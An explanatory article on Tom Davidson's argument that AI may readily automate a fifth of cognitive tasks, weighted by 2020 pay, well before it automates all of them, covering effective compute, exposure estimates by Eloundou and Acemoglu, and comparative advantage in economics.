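# Partial automation: why AI may automate a fifth of cognitive tasks long before it automates all of them

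## The claim and the argument behind it

Partial automation is the automation of some tasks in an economy but not others. It is already common. Machines have taken over weaving, connecting telephone calls and adding up columns of figures, while people have kept the work around those tasks. Artificial intelligence might one day be able to do all the thinking that people are now paid to do. The claim is that AI may be able to do a sizeable share of that thinking, such as a fifth, long before it can do all of it.

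The claim comes from Tom Davidson, who in 2023 was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he called these milestones 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and wrote that AI's comparative advantages "might allow it to automate 20% of tasks long before" it could automate everything. He was uncertain about this, as his probabilities show.

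The length of the interval matters because society and researchers can use that time to learn from AI that is powerful but still limited. In a May 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Davidson said that the risks would be "a lot more intense" if AI went from notably below human ability to superhuman ability within a single year, since people would have little time to notice a system misbehaving and correct it.

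### Tasks, automation and effective compute

The claim is about tasks, and each job is made up of many of them. In a note to the report, as published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This covers much more than office work. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the purely physical labour falls outside the definition. Driving counts because the hard part is deciding what the car should do, while connecting a computer to the steering and brakes is easy. Carrying boxes out of a house does not count, but working out the order in which to carry them does. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, so a fifth of cognitive tasks means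 a fifth by value, not by number.

A task counts as automated in Davidson's sense only if it no longer needs a person. A translator who works twice as fast with an AI draft is being assisted, because the translator is still doing the job. Davidson's word "readily" also requires that replacing the people be profitable, and that organisations be able to finish the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year if they make it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. A system that could do any cognitive task would not be 100%-AI if the world had only enough computing power to run one copy.

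However, both milestones measure what AI could do, so they can be reached before AI has replaced anyone, and actual use may lag well behind. Davidson guessed that it would take around ten years to go from deploying AI in 20% of economic tasks to deploying it in more than 95%, if the AI did what its developers intended, but he said he was not confident in this guess.

Davidson uses effective compute to measure how much harder one milestone is than the other. Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust it until it performs well on examples. These operations are usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step. Training the large language models of early 2023 took roughly 10^24 FLOP, or a million million million million. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations,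 so a raw count understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the physical computation by the quality of the algorithms relative to 2020. Doubling both the computation and the quality of the algorithms quadruples effective compute.

Researchers count these quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they grow so fast. The difficulty gap, which the report calls the "effective FLOP gap", is how many times more effective compute 100%-AI needs than 20%-AI. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, but he thought anything from about one (ten times) to about eight (a hundred million times) was plausible.

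This unit rests on the assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to build fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020. Many people doubt that, but Davidson thought the conclusions in his post, including the one about comparative advantage, would hold even for readers who reject the assumption.

### A landscape under rising water

Davidson explained the difficulty gap with an older image, the roboticist Hans Moravec's landscape of human competence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Advancing computer performance is water slowly flooding the landscape. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, driving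 out human calculators and record clerks but leaving most people dry, and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years. He was therefore forecasting about a century of partial automation, though he did not weight tasks by what people earn from them.

In Davidson's version, the land under water is the work that AI can readily perform. 20%-AI is the water level that covers a fifth of the land, measured by value, and the difficulty gap is the further rise needed to cover the rest. How long that rise takes depends on the speed of the water and the shape of the land, which nobody has measured. If the land is a broad plain with mountains behind it, a fifth of it floods early and the summits stay dry for a long time. If it is closer to a plateau, the water may take a long time to reach the top and then cover nearly everything at once.

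Moravec attributed the unevenness to people, who are strong at what long mattered for survival and weak at things remote from it. A computer's potential, he wrote, extends uniformly over all tasks. Davidson added that AI also has strengths and weaknesses, which come from how developers train it. Language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, so he expected them to be good at drafting an email or a newspaper article. He expected them to be much worse at planning where the equipment should go on a factory floor, partly because some of the know-how exists only in the workers' heads. The height of a point on the map therefore reflects how AI compares with people at that task, and a task that people find difficult, such as arithmetic, can lie very low.

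### What Davidson believed

Davidson thought it as likely as not that less than three years would separate 20%-AI from 100%-AI. The table gives the probabilities from his post, all conditional on AI that can do every cognitive task arriving by 2100. The right-hand column shows the probabilities he would have given if his median estimate of the computation needed for such AI had been 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms. His actual median was 10^36, a hundred thousand times as much.

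| Time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI | Davidson's probability | With the lower compute requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

Davidson also put about 40% on an interval of more than five years, and the report leaves roughly a 10% chance of more than twenty. He therefore considered a long interval a serious possibility, but not the most likely outcome. Citing him for the view that AI will automate a fifth of cognitive work long before the rest misrepresents a minority scenario as his forecast.

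The 40% rested on two considerations. First, progress might slow down by the time 20%-AI exists, for instance because developers already use most of the world's AI chips for training and can no longer grow by taking a larger share. Second, 100%-AI might be much harder to build than 20%-AI, and Davidson named comparative advantage as the key reason. An AI has a comparative advantage at a task if, compared with a human, it is relatively better at that task than at others. An AI that is worse than an accountant at both checking invoices and calming an angry client still has a comparative advantage at invoices if it falls less far short there. As the AI improves, it catches up on invoices first, and if its shortfall with clients is large enough, catching up there may take many more years.

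Davidson derived these numbers from a simulation, then used his judgement to adjust them for what the simulation leaves out. He described them as not robust, meaning that new arguments could easily change them a lot and that he would probably find them unreasonable in hindsight. They also depend on which tasks one counts. For tasks in AI research and development alone, his median was five years, because he expected AI to begin automating that field sooner than the economy at large.

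By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he had come to think that his figure of 10^36 operations was too high, because of the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring. He said that a lower figure would make the transition even faster. The right-hand column of the table may therefore better reflect the direction in which his view was moving, though he did not commit himself to its numbers.

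### Why a fifth

Davidson wanted a starting point at which AI could already have a massive economic effect but had not yet transformed everything. He called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". A threshold of 5% seemed too low to him because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes. In the interview, he gave the example of driving, using an illustrative figure of 2% or so of all economic tasks. AI that could drive and do two other things of that size would pass 5%, but this would reveal little about its abilities elsewhere. At 50%, the world might already be in the middle of the transformation that the measure is supposed to give warning of. Davidson roughly estimated that AI at the 20% threshold could add some $10 trillion a year to world output, which was about $100 trillion when he wrote.

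A threshold of 15% or 30% instead of 20% would lengthen or shorten the interval somewhat, but the reasons for expecting a wait would be the same.

### The four premises

Davidson did not set his reasoning out as a numbered argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI's ability relative to people is uneven across tasks.
2. The tasks that suit AI add up to a fifth of cognitive work by value.
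3. Organisations can automate those tasks separately from the rest.
4. The remaining tasks are so much harder for AI that the wait for them is long.

The argument has two conclusions. The weaker one, that AI will automate a fifth of cognitive tasks before it automates all of them, follows from the first three premises. If AI improves without sudden jumps and some tasks are easier for it than others, it must automate some fifth of the work before the whole, though perhaps only a few months before. The stronger conclusion, that the gap will be long, also requires the fourth premise. In Davidson's own central forecast, AI automates a fifth of the tasks first and all of them about three years later.

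A competing view is that intelligence is close to a single scale, rather than uneven across tasks. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and on this view a similar difference might be enough to take an AI from automating less than 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. This is one of Davidson's main reasons for thinking that the difficulty gap could be as small as a factor of ten. But he also pointed out that the comparison depends on assuming that AI won't have large advantages at particular tasks.

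Even an AI with very uneven abilities might not automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. That depends on whether it happens to be good at tasks that account for a large share of wages. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but few people earn a living at chess.

Davidson himself raised the main difficulty with separating tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that the parts of his own work were so intertwined that he could not hand 20% of it to GPT-4. Firms have usually spent decades reorganizing work so that a fairly simple machine could do a distinct part of it, as they did when they moved from paper files to computer records. If AI advances too quickly for firms to do this, the first system able to take over a fifth of a person's job may have to understand nearly all of it, and would be close to doing the whole job. 20%-AI would then arrive later than the unevenness of AI's abilities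 suggests, which would shorten the interval between it and AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

The length of the wait depends on how fast effective compute grows as well as on the difficulty gap. Davidson estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to cross, and at a hundredfold a year it takes two. He expected growth to accelerate as AI took over more of the work of improving AI. In the extreme case, the first fifth of tasks would include all of AI research and development. He thought developers could then carry out a training run with a hundred times the effective compute of the previous one within a few months, so even a wide difficulty gap would be crossed quickly.

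## What counts as a fifth of cognitive tasks

By a fifth of cognitive tasks, Davidson means tasks that made up a fifth of what people earned for cognitive work in 2020. Whether an AI has reached that level depends on which tasks are included, how much weight each one gets, and what counts as automatable. Different choices can put the same AI well below or well above a fifth.

### Weighting tasks by pay

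Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* contains the weighting rule in a footnote:

weight of a task = pay that everyone earns while doing it ÷ pay that everyone earns for all their work

Each person's contribution to the numerator is the time they spend on the task multiplied by their hourly pay. Someone who earns $30 an hour and spends ten hours a week answering emails adds $300 a week to the total for emails. Strictly, the denominator should include only pay for cognitive work, but total pay is a workable approximation.

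An imaginary economy with five cognitive tasks shows how much the choice of weights matters.

| Task | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Total pay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 250 | $16 | $4,000 | 8% |
| Answering routine customer questions | 300 | $20 | $6,000 | 12% |
| Diagnosing faulty equipment | 200 | $50 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Negotiating contracts | 150 | $80 | $12,000 | 24% |
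| Designing new products | 100 | $180 | $18,000 | 36% |
| All tasks | 1,000 | | $50,000 | 100% |

An AI that could only enter data and answer routine questions could do two of the five tasks, or 40% by simple count. Those two tasks take up 55% of working hours but account for only $10,000 of the $50,000 in pay, which is exactly a fifth. An AI that could only design new products would reach 20% by count, 10% by hours and 36% by pay.

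The result of simple counting also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If negotiating contracts were listed as ten separate steps, the economy would have fourteen tasks, and the AI's share would drop from 40% to 14% even though its abilities were the same. Shares of hours or pay avoid this problem because the parts of a task add up to the whole. Hours measure how much human time AI could free, while pay measures how much employers spend on the work, and so roughly how much output the work contributes. Davidson chose pay because he wanted to measure economic effect.

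### From ability to replacement

The word "readily" excludes tasks that AI could do only after a long reorganisation. For example, an AI might be able to assess an insurance company's claims only after staff digitise thirty years of paper files and rewrite the company's procedures. The AI can readily assess the claims if this work would take six months and pay for itself, but not if it would take three years even as a priority.

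Automating a task also requires enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it, which the *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates with emails. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only once there is enough computing power for it to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The number of copies needed can also grow over time. When AI takes over email, some of the people it replaces may move into programming, and AI then has to match the output of more programmers before it can replace them all. This requirement had little effect on Davidson's forecast. According to a note in the Open Philanthropy version, it changed the length of the interval by less than a year in most cases, because computing power for running the AI was rarely the constraint in his simulations.

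Even with enough copies of the AI, insurers might keep their claims assessors because regulators forbid the change or customers distrust it. A survey of what companies use AI for can therefore produce a much lower figure than Davidson's measure.

The measure also leaves out what the AI costs to run. Davidson justified this with a rough calculation. Renting a chip commonly used for AI then cost about $1 an hour, and such a chip performed about 10^14 operations a second. A standard estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so running the equivalent of a brain would cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to keep falling. He added that heavy demand for chips could push prices up again, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In that case, he wrote, it would be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can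 first do the task.

Ten dollars an hour is more than the world's average pay, which is about $7 an hour if roughly 3.5 billion workers each work 2,000 hours a year and together receive about $50 trillion. However, people who earn less than $10 an hour account for a much smaller share of the world's pay than of its workers, so this matters less when tasks are weighted by pay. Many tasks also need far less computation than a brain uses. For example, calculators do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of that amount.

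### The $10 trillion yardstick

Davidson reached his figure of $10 trillion a year for 20%-AI by assuming that about half of the world's $100 trillion output went to workers and taking a fifth of that half. By the same arithmetic, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. He used this to estimate roughly how much the AI of the early 2020s could automate. Estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, though he noted that its effect on output might be larger than its sales.

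He acknowledged that the $10 trillion is approximate. It is too high because the $50 trillion includes pay for physical labour. If, for illustration, a quarter of all pay were for purely physical work, a fifth of cognitive tasks would be worth $7.5 trillion. Other effects make the estimate too low. AI that costs less than the people it replaces would probably do more of the work than they did, as happens when any service becomes cheaper. Higher output would also leave more to invest and could speed up research.

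The yardstick also depends on what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. If they find equally productive work elsewhere, the economy gains what they produce there. If they stay unemployed, it mainly saves their wages, and total output may hardly rise. Davidson's growth model assumes that they move to other work at once. In a simplified version without machines or buildings, automating 20% of tasks lets the same number of people concentrate on the remaining 80%, which raises output by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the factor rises to at most about 1.95, because the tasks that people still do limit output. These gains are much larger than $10 trillion on a base of $100 trillion, partly because the simplified version attributes all output to labour instead of half of it. The $10 trillion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate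 of the value of the automated work, not as a forecast of growth.

### Hard cases

Plumbers earn a single hourly rate for thinking and manual work, which they often do at the same time, so someone has to decide how much of the pay belongs to each. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) splits "diagnose and repair heating systems", an entry in the US government's O*NET database of occupations and their tasks, into two parts. It treats the diagnosis as purely digital, although it takes judgement. The repair takes less judgement but requires manual work in an unpredictable space. Davidson would count more of the repair as cognitive, because a brain has to guide the hands.

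On a strict reading of Davidson's definition, 100%-AI would also require suitable robots, even though he meant to measure thinking alone. Suppose an AI knows exactly how a plumber's hands should move, but nobody sells a robot that could carry out the instructions. Working out those movements counts as a cognitive task, yet no plumbing firm could profitably hand it over to the AI within a year.

In 2020 accountants used software for their sums, so almost nobody earned money by doing long division. Long division therefore has a weight close to zero, and a faster calculator would add nothing to AI's share. Accountants were still paid to decide which figures to add up and to notice when one looked wrong, so those tasks have weight. Arithmetic would have had a substantial weight in a list from 1900, when offices employed people to do sums all day. Tasks that older AI systems had taken over by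 2020 do not count towards the 20% either, because people were no longer paid to do them.

Suppose an office worker used to spend nine minutes writing an email and one minute rereading it. An AI now writes the draft, and the worker spends four minutes checking facts and correcting the tone. The AI has taken over 90% of the old task, but the worker's time has fallen by only 60% because checking takes three minutes longer. Checking a machine's output hardly existed as a task in 2020, so it has almost no weight. To avoid overstating what AI can do, drafting should count as automated only if the drafts need no more checking than a competent colleague's would. This fits Davidson's requirement that the AI's emails be as productive as those they replace.

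Proofreading a document and giving medical advice are bundles of smaller tasks, which may contain smaller ones still. Davidson wanted his tasks to be the smallest units, so that AI would either be able to do one or not. But there is no obvious place to stop dividing. Writing a report includes looking up a number, which includes opening a file, and if one divides finely enough, software can do a very large share of the pieces. The word "readily" limits which pieces count. Passing work to a machine and taking it back takes time, so a piece counts only if the saving is worth more than the handover. An AI's share therefore depends on how well firms can divide up jobs as well as on how capable the AI is.

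What counts as a fifth of cognitive tasks can also depend on the order in which firms automate them. AI can check invoices much more easily once suppliers send them in a standard digital form, so automating the supplier's task makes the buyer's task easier to automate. Davidson listed this dependence between neighbouring tasks as a weakness of his measure and did not model it.

### Objections to a fixed list

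People keep inventing new kinds of work, so a list of tasks from 2020 leaves out any invented since. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, treat the creation of new tasks as one of four kinds of technological change. The others are making workers better at what they already do, making machines more productive, and automating tasks. AI might therefore be able to do much of what people did in 2020 while many people earn their living from newer kinds of work.

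Davidson proposed treating new tasks as new applications of existing tasks that AI cannot yet do. The new occupation of moderating an online community, for example, combines writing, judging people's intentions and calming disputes, all of which people did before. This approach works well for the 100% milestone, since an AI that could do every cognitive task of 2020 would probably manage most combinations of them. It is less convincing for the 20% milestone. People who lose tasks to AI have reason to move into work that it does badly, so the new tasks may be harder for AI than the average task of 2020. An AI that could do a fifth of the cognitive work of 2020 might therefore be able to do much less than a fifth of the cognitive work of 2035.

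The problem is more obvious over two centuries. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. Measured against a list of tasks from 1800, automation passed 20% long ago, yet people still have plenty of paid work. So the share of an old list that has been automated is a poor guide to how much work is left for people.

There are two replies. Much of the farm work that machines replaced was physical, so a list of cognitive tasks from 1800 would show less automation than a list of all tasks. More importantly, Davidson needs the list to remain a fair description of the economy only until AI has passed both milestones. If AI reaches 20% within a decade or two of 2020 and 100% a few years later, most of the list will still describe recognisable work. But if the interval lasts for decades, the list will be badly out of date by the end of it, which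 makes the measure less reliable.

Updating the weights every year can shrink the measured share of automated tasks, because of a pattern named after the economist William Baumol. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and the parts that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Farming has shrunk as a share of output in this way, while education and health care have grown. In the imaginary economy above, suppose AI does the data entry and routine questions for a tenth of what people used to earn. Spending on the two tasks falls from $10,000 to $1,000. If spending on everything else stays at $40,000, their share drops from 20% to about 2.4%. Even if firms buy three times as much of these services as before, the share is only about 7%.

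Updating the weights by current pay would give automated tasks a weight of zero, because nobody would earn anything from them any more. The measured level of automation would then stay at zero however many tasks AI took over. Davidson avoids this by keeping the weights of 2020. As a result, no current statistic shows how close AI is to 20%. AI companies' share of world spending, for example, could be only a few per cent even when AI is doing a fifth of the cognitive work of 2020.

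Another complaint is that pay is a poor guide to importance. Parents who look after their own children earn nothing for it, so their work has no weight. A programmer in Zurich adds far more to a task's weight than one in Dhaka who does it equally well. Licensing rules and bargaining power also raise some people's pay without making their work more useful.

Hulten's theorem partly justifies weighting tasks by pay. In an efficient economy, a small saving on one task raises total output in proportion to that task's share of total costs. If labour is the main cost and wages roughly reflect what people contribute, pay is the right weight for small improvements, but not for large ones. A safety inspector may earn 1% of the wages on a building site, but the whole site stops if nobody does the inspection.

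The pay for a task is also little guide to how dangerous automating it would be. AI that speeds up its own development could matter far more than one would guess from AI researchers' salaries. Davidson therefore used separate weights for research and development, based on each task's share of that work, and warned that dangerous abilities might develop long before signs of AI appeared in the economy.

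### Exposure is a different quantity

Davidson admitted that there was no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks that AI can do, and some risk that such concepts were artefacts of his growth model. Most published percentages instead measure exposure, meaning whether AI could help with a task. The figure of 20% also appears in that literature, with a different meaning.

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model with a simple chat interface could at least halve the time it takes, without loss of quality. It counted as indirectly exposed if saving that much time would require additional software built around the model, such as a tool that searches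 a company's documents. The middle of their three summary measures gives directly exposed tasks full weight and indirectly exposed tasks half weight. They estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation. An AI that halved the time for every task but always needed a person to direct it would score 100% on their exposure measure. It could score close to zero on Davidson's measure if the time saved came from people working faster rather than from AI taking over whole pieces of the work.

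The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu turned such ratings into a forecast, which he first circulated in 2024 and published in final form as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He weighted the exposed tasks by pay and found that they made up 19.9% of the US economy. To estimate how many of them firms could profitably automate or speed up within ten years, he used a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that about 23% of the tasks such systems could do would be worth handing to them. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks then gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because later applications would involve tasks that are harder for AI to learn. He expected total output to rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics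 of AI?*

We can't tell from the 20% or the 4.6% how close AI was to Davidson's threshold. The 20% includes tasks that a person would still do, only faster, and the 4.6% is a forecast of profitable use, not a limit on what AI can do. Both also date from an early stage of the technology. The raters judged the language models of early 2023, and the 23% came from a different kind of AI, which firms often had to spend heavily to adapt to each use. A general language model can cost much less to set up.

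*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that Acemoglu's formula is simple but objects that it leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps his framework but counts whole jobs instead of tasks, treating a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job with six automatable activities out of ten counts in full, while a job with four does not count at all, so the result is not comparable with a share of tasks.

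*AI Economics* (2026), a blog analysis, compares Acemoglu's forecast with a more optimistic one from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It breaks both into the same factors: the share of tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those where using it is cost-effective, labour's share of income, and the time saved per task. The two forecasts use nearly the same share of tasks. They differ because Acemoglu's estimate of the time saved, which he took from controlled experiments, is much smaller. So people can agree on how many tasks AI affects and still disagree widely about its economic effect.

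The estimated share has also gone up. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga criticised Acemoglu for treating AI's abilities as fixed, and used three language models to classify 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities across 923 US occupations. They kept Eloundou's question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but assessed separately the thinking, physical equipment and legal permission a task requires. They estimate that 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks within AI's reach in all three respects. For another 19.6%, the obstacle is a professional standard, a law or the need for a human to take moral responsibility. They also report that a comparison of seven leading exposure measures found that they differ most on the most exposed occupations, which matter most for a threshold of a fifth.

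As a very rough conversion into Davidson's terms, if AI halved the time spent on the tasks in the 40.2%, it would free about 20% of all working time. That would correspond to 20%-AI only if the saved half consisted of complete subtasks that no longer needed a person, firms could make the change profitably within a year, and shares of US hours were a good substitute for shares of world pay. The classification does not establish any of these conditions.

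## Comparative advantage and uneven ability

Economists use comparative advantage to explain who does which work, while Davidson used the term to explain which work AI will be able to do first. Both uses compare AI with people task by task, but they can lead to different conclusions. In the economists' sense, an AI can have a comparative advantage without being able to replace anyone, and people can have one even after AI is better than them at every task.

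### Ricardo's principle

The idea dates from 1817, when the British economist David Ricardo explained in *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* why a country might import goods that it could make with less labour than the country selling them. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 men to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal therefore needs less labour for both, which is called an absolute advantage.

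However, the 90 men who make Portugal's cloth could have made one and an eighth times the wine instead, while England's 100 cloth workers could have made only five sixths of it. England gives up less wine to make the cloth, so it has a comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal has one in wine. Portugal does best to make wine and buy its cloth from England. Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who both make shoes and hats. If one is a fifth better at hats and a third better at shoes, both gain when he makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

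The same calculation works for a person and an AI. The figures here are invented.

| | Invoices checked per hour | Complaints settled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 2 |
| AI | 40 | 3 |
| AI's output ÷ person's output | 4 | 1.5 |

The AI has an absolute advantage at both tasks, but its comparative advantage is in checking invoices, where its lead is larger. The AI leaves about 13 invoices unchecked for each extra complaint it settles, while the person leaves only five. Suppose a firm has one AI and one person, and both divide their day between the two tasks. If the firm moves three of the person's hours from invoices to complaints, and two of the AI's hours from complaints to invoices, it settles as many complaints as before and checks 50 more invoices.

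### When a machine takes over a task

Most firms can rent more machines or hire more people, so their choice depends on what each costs. Economists who model production as a set of tasks have a simple rule for this. As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, formulate it, a firm uses a machine for a task when

machine's productivity ÷ person's productivity ≥ machine's rental price ÷ wage

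The rule follows from comparing the cost of a unit of work. A machine that costs $20 an hour and checks 40 invoices an hour costs 50 cents per invoice. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten an hour costs $3 per invoice. The machine is four times as productive as the clerk and its hourly price is two thirds of the wage, so the firm uses the machine.

The next table, again with invented figures, ranks six tasks by the ratio on the left of the rule. It assumes a wage of $30 an hour for every task and work of equal quality. The last column gives the highest rental price at which the machine is worth using.

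| Task | AI's productivity ÷ person's | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing recordings | 20 | $600 |
| Checking invoices | 4 | $120 |
| Translating manuals | 1.5 | $45 |
| Writing market analyses | 0.6 | $18 |
| Calming angry clients | 0.3 | $9 |
| Negotiating long contracts | 0.05 | $1.50 |

When AI costs $100 an hour, firms use it only for transcription and invoices. At $30 they also use it for translation, and at $10 for market analyses, even though it produces less per hour than a person does at that task. At $5 they use it to deal with angry clients as well, and at $1 they use it for all six tasks.

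Higher wages, like cheaper machines, make it profitable to automate more tasks. Joseph Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, found that only highly productive countries adopt technologies that save labour but require more machinery. In a country where clerks earn $3 an hour, the break-even price for checking invoices drops from $120 to $12, so a firm that can rent the machine for $20 keeps its clerks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, describe how automation can lead to further automation. People who work alongside more machines produce more in the remaining tasks, which raises their wages and makes it profitable to automate more of those tasks.

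Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed this approach furthest. In the models that Acemoglu and colleagues review, each type of worker and machine has a comparative advantage at certain tasks, and these advantages determine which workers or machines can take over the work of others. This assumes that a firm can reassign each task separately, but closely connected workflows can prevent that.

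### Keeping work that AI does better

People in these models can keep tasks at which AI is better. The economics writer Noah Smith explains why in his 2024 Noahpinion essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, the same computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour's appointment, producing $1,000 of value, or an AI electrical engineer, producing $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. It makes more sense for the human to see the patient, because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth as much.

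This only works if computing power is scarce and people do not need it themselves. Smith acknowledges that AI could also compete with people for energy, and compares this to what happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human labour needed to keep them were worth more in other uses. In the repost, he stressed that he had only argued that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, and that they might depend on limits on data centres.

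*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo agrees that human work would keep some value, because it frees computing power for other uses. But employers would never pay a person more than it costs to get the same work from AI. Suppose computing power in the doctor example becomes so plentiful that an hour of the AI doctor costs $500. Patients value a fifth of that hour, which costs $100, as much as the human's whole appointment, so the human cannot charge more than $100. In the model, average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but the economy grows so much faster than wages that labour's share of income falls towards zero.

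Restrepo also explains why people and AI would not divide the essential work as England and Portugal divide cloth and wine in Ricardo's example. If AI did only some of the essential tasks, their output would keep growing while the output of the tasks left to people did not. Eventually it would be worth putting computing power into those tasks too. This is consistent with Ricardo, because only one of two trading partners has to specialise, and a very large one may make both goods.

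The disagreement is partly about how scarce computing power will be. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, gives a reason to expect lasting scarcity. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold in two years, but chipmakers can fit only about 140 times as many transistors into a given area before the transistors reach the width of an atom. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 280-fold fall came from smaller and better-trained models, which the size of an atom does not limit.

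An economy like the one in Smith's example would not yet have 100%-AI, because it lacks the computing power to replace every doctor at a profit.

### Davidson's sense of the term

Davidson used "comparative advantage" to mean that AI's ability relative to people is much higher at some tasks than at others. He expected AI to be cheap to run, so he was less interested in prices than in how much developers must improve AI before it can do a given task.

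Ricardo's comparative advantage depends only on where the AI performs best relative to a human, but for Davidson the AI must also do a task well enough to automate it, however cheap the AI becomes. An AI that finds half the errors a clerk would find in a batch of invoices, and does even worse with angry clients, has a comparative advantage at invoices. But a firm cannot replace the clerk with two copies of the AI, because both will probably miss the same errors.

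How much the ratios vary also matters. Davidson illustrated this with a graph adapted from one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. Most tasks form a hump, and a thin tail to its left contains the tasks AI can do while still much less capable than people overall. Davidson placed the AI of early 2023 in that tail. A large tail or a wide hump corresponds to the plain with mountains behind it in Moravec's landscape, and a small tail with a narrow hump corresponds to the plateau.

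### What makes a task suit AI

Davidson's list of advantages starts with the length of the task. A model that predicts the next word can be corrected after every word. An AI learning to manage a two-year building project would have to wait two years for the result, and even then it would be unclear which of thousands of decisions had caused it. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that if each training example took a year of thinking instead of a second, training a model of the same size would take about 30 million times as much computation, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson gave this calculation little weight, because researchers disagree about whether tasks have a meaningful length in this sense.

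AI also does well at tasks that resemble its original training. A language model that has read thousands of tenancy agreements can draft another one with little further help. If the original training is not enough, developers can add examples of people doing the task, where these exist. Translation has plenty of examples because publishers and parliaments have produced millions of sentences in more than one language, but hardly anyone has recorded how a head nurse settles an argument between colleagues.

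Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and programmers can often test software faster than they can write it. Developers can let an AI attempt such problems millions of times and train it on the attempts that succeed. Users can also rely on a checked answer without trusting the AI. Other work, such as writing a hospital's ten-year staffing plan, has no comparable test.

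AI systems can also practice in simulations, if the simulations are accurate. A simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, so an AI can learn chess by playing against itself. But simulated towels do not crease quite like real ones, so a robot that folds them perfectly in simulation may fail with real towels.

Other advantages come from the nature of computers. An AI can memorise far more than a person, which helps when checking a prescription against thousands of known drug interactions. It does not need sleep or get bored, so it is well suited to watching a company's network for intruders all night.

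AI has to be more reliable at tasks where mistakes do more harm. A clumsy sentence in a draft email takes a few seconds to correct, but a driving error at a junction can kill someone. An AI could be as good as people on average at both writing emails and driving, and still be usable only for the emails.

These differences can greatly affect how much computation training takes. Davidson compared AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI. Both had somewhat more than 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but AlphaStar took over 10,000 times as much computation to train. He attributed this partly to slower feedback and noisier data. Developers also add to the unevenness by designing special systems for some tasks and ignoring others.

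### What has changed since 2023

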